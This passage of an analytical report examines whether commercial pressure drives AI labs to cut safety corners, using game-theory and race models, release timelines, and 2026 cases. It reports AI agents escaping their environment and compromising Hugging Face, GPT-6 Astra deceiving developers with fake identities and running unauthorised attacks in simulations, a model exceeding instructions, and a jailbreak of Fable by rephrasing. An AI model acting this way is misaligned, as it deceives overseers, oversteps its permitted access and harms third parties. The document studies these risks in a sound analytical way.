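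A lab could also meet customer demand by taking compute from research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about $2.4 billion of compute to serve customers and perhaps $6.5 billion for research. If customers' use had doubled and Anthropic had been unable to buy more compute, research would have lost about 37% of its share. Quarterly figures on how a lab divides its compute would show whether strong sales slow its research in this way.

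Safety measures need compute too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. If that applied to everything a lab ran, a data centre that could have handled 120 tasks would handle 100.

### When caution costs sales

Suppose two labs have finished similar models. Each can launch now or spend two more months on safety tests. If they launch at the same time, they split $10 billion of sales equally. If only one waits, the other takes $7 billion. A lab that skips the tests also loses an average of $1 billion to lawsuits, repairs and damaged trust.

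| | Lab B tests first | Lab B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests first | A: $5 billion, B: $5 billion | A: $3 billion, B: $6 billion |
| Lab A launches now | A: $6 billion, B: $3 billion | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion |

Lab A earns $1 billion more by launching now, whatever Lab B does, and Lab B is in the same position. Both therefore launch and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested.

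Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can, for this reason, lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They also name forces that encourage safety, including legal liability, reputation and buyers' demands. In the example, these forces set the size of the $1 billion penalty. If the penalty rose above $2 billion, each lab would do better by testing first, even if the other didn't.

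When such forces are too weak, the labs need to cooperate. Askell and colleagues expect this to be easier when companies trust each other, gain little by breaking an agreement and lose little by being the only one to keep it. Here a lab gains $1 billion by breaking an agreement to test, while the other lab gets $3 billion instead of $5 billion. The table leaves out harm to other people, so even a choice that is best for both labs may be too risky for everyone else.

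*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins outright. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

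Suppose both of two teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it scores *s*(1 − *e*) on average, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its average score is then just below *s* − Δ too. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

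With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With half the enmity, it can afford 0.4. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these average risks:

| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | No one's capability, including their own | 50% |
| Two | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% |
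| Two | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% |
| Five | 1 | Everyone's capability | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does more information, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions.

Falling behind does a lab less harm in the market for AI models than in this race. A lab can recover, as OpenAI did when its business sales doubled in the third quarter, and many customers pay two labs at once. Commercial pressure alone should therefore lead labs to cut fewer corners than the model implies. But a lab that expects the first self-improving AI to decide the whole contest may still behave as the model implies.

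### OpenAI's cancelled model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

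In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had already paused parts of its model development that summer, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These decisions suggest that sales do not always override caution.

The cancellation may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Companies don't want an agent that lies to them or does things they haven't authorised, so releasing the model could have driven away some customers while attracting others. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers probably waited at most about seven weeks past the original date for an upgrade.

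Sales then fell short of OpenAI's internal target by about $12 billion a year at November's pace. Even if cancelling the model caused the entire shortfall, it would have cost the company only about $1 billion a month in sales. The true figure is probably lower, since insiders partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

OpenAI's standards also left a risky model on the market. Jackson cites a UK AI Security Institute report, published the same day, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

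Some people suspected that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 to make its technology sound more powerful. Jackson doubts this, because investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that governments should not leave such decisions to companies with strong financial reasons to get them wrong.

### Anthropic's pause commitments and restricted models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped these unilateral commitments, arguing that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

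The two-lab example predicts this decision, because a lab that waits alone loses $2 billion in sales. But a lab with no interest in money might also refuse to stop alone if it believed its rivals would build something more dangerous. The test is whether Anthropic would stop under a rule that applied to every lab.

Anthropic says it wants such a rule. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company urged every lab, including itself, to prepare to slow down together in case AI starts to develop its own replacements. Mowshowitz similarly reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will accept slower development only if the whole industry does. No industry-wide agreement exists, so Anthropic has not had to keep this promise.

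Two months after changing its policy, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, and restricted access to them. Each customer it turns away is a possible lost sale, so the company was still willing to limit a release on its own. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because a lab that is short of compute can't serve everyone anyway, and it may be able to sell the same capacity to users of its other models.

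Anthropic also loses sales when it enforces its rules, because customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that stricter enforcement could affect growth. At third-quarter sales levels, losing all these customers would reduce revenue by $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Even if serving them cost 15% of that revenue, the lost income would exceed the quarter's $567 million operating loss.

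This is a substantial sacrifice if Anthropic goes through with it, but only part of it is for safety. Customers can break commercial terms by reselling access without permission, which threatens Anthropic's income more than it threatens the public. The published figures don't show whether Anthropic was slow to act against these customers or whether the violations were hard to detect.

### What the filing says about automated research

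Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November added warnings about using AI to develop better AI. According to 凤凰网, the company wrote that its models could improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. It had not promptly noticed a large increase in its own research speed, and said this could happen again.

Anthropic also expects that it may soon reach its policy's threshold for very rapid progress driven by AI. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) specifies that the warning is about future models and that no current model has crossed the threshold. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The company told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering changing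 its policy to guarantee this.

Automated research could make the effect of sales on releases much stronger. A coding agent is both a product and a research tool, so Anthropic can sell it to customers and use it to build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure greatly overstates the gain in research speed, which METR later estimated at about twofold. OpenAI is automating research too, and said in September that it had built an "automated research intern".

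Sceptics point out that a company selling shares benefits from sounding close to a breakthrough. The State of AI, a publication on the industry, replies that a prospectus differs from ordinary publicity because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors about risks. But liability gives a company more reason to disclose a risk than to avoid exaggerating it, since investors are much less likely to sue over a danger that never arrived than over one the company left out. The admission that Anthropic was slow to notice its own acceleration is more convincing, since it is embarrassing and describes something that has already happened.

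Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the filing makes Anthropic sound like a normal business by playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to the cover of the S-1, Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty legally allows its directors to give up sales for safety, but doesn't specify how much.

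### Critics and the case for staying at the frontier

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitments. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

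Some Anthropic researchers share part of this view. In September Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that he believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, so a reputation for caution can help a lab recruit staff but can also lead them to leave.

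Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a company must be at the frontier to have influence. It says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who focus on safety to lead than to leave the field to others. This plan depends on commercial success, because only a company with very large sales or very patient investors can afford to develop frontier models.

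In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful lab reduces risk only if it has a clear lead, because it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. A careful lab that is level with its rivals adds to the competition and raises the risk. Anthropic leads in revenue, but its best model and OpenAI's are about equal on Epoch's capability index, so it has little technical lead to give up. A lab might still influence others by setting an example or helping governments write rules. OpenAI now supports shared limits too, but Anthropic can't take all the credit, because OpenAI also had its own security failures to learn from.

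OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, praises competition for driving progress and giving people choice, but calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

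OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Labs need a common measure to check whether others are keeping an agreement. But in the race model, information about capabilities raises the risk when no agreement exists, so publishing the scores before labs agree on limits could do harm.

Other obstacles are political. Sam Altman told employees in September that rivals might refuse to join a voluntary pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause because China won't. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

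### What release dates can show

A year of launches at the two labs looks like this:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview with restricted access |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6, after a government request to stagger it | Fable |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), then Sol and Luna | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 (9 November) |

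The list is incomplete, but it offers little evidence that competition has made OpenAI launch more often since the spring. The company's main models came out about two months apart between April and June, and a little over two months apart after that. Version numbers are a poor measure of progress, however. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap", so each release may add more capability even if releases are no closer together.

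Both labs often launched in the same month, but labs that release this often will seem to be racing even when they aren't responding to each other. If two labs each release a model every ten weeks with no regard for the other, any launch has a 40% chance of falling within two weeks of one by the rival. With three such rivals, the chance is 78%.

Governments also affect release dates. In June, US officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The same month, the government issued an order over Fable after Amazon researchers found they could get it to give information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions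 in revenue to a similar order. Labs with large sales have more to lose from a government ban, so commercial success can make them more cautious about releasing models.

Release dates alone aren't enough to separate the effect of commercial pressure from that of technical progress, because both rise together. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more research, and better coding agents speed up that research. A lab might release a model in September because a rival is about to launch, because it has just finished the model, or because new chips have arrived, and the date would be the same in each case.

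The time between the end of training and release would be more informative. Suppose a lab normally tests its models for ten weeks but takes only six whenever a rival has just launched. Technical progress could explain why the model was ready sooner, but not why the lab tested it for less time. If testing takes ten weeks regardless of what rivals do, while training gets shorter, faster research is the better explanation. The planned and actual dates would help too, as would a list of the tests a lab dropped or postponed. A lab could publish all of this without revealing how it trained the model.
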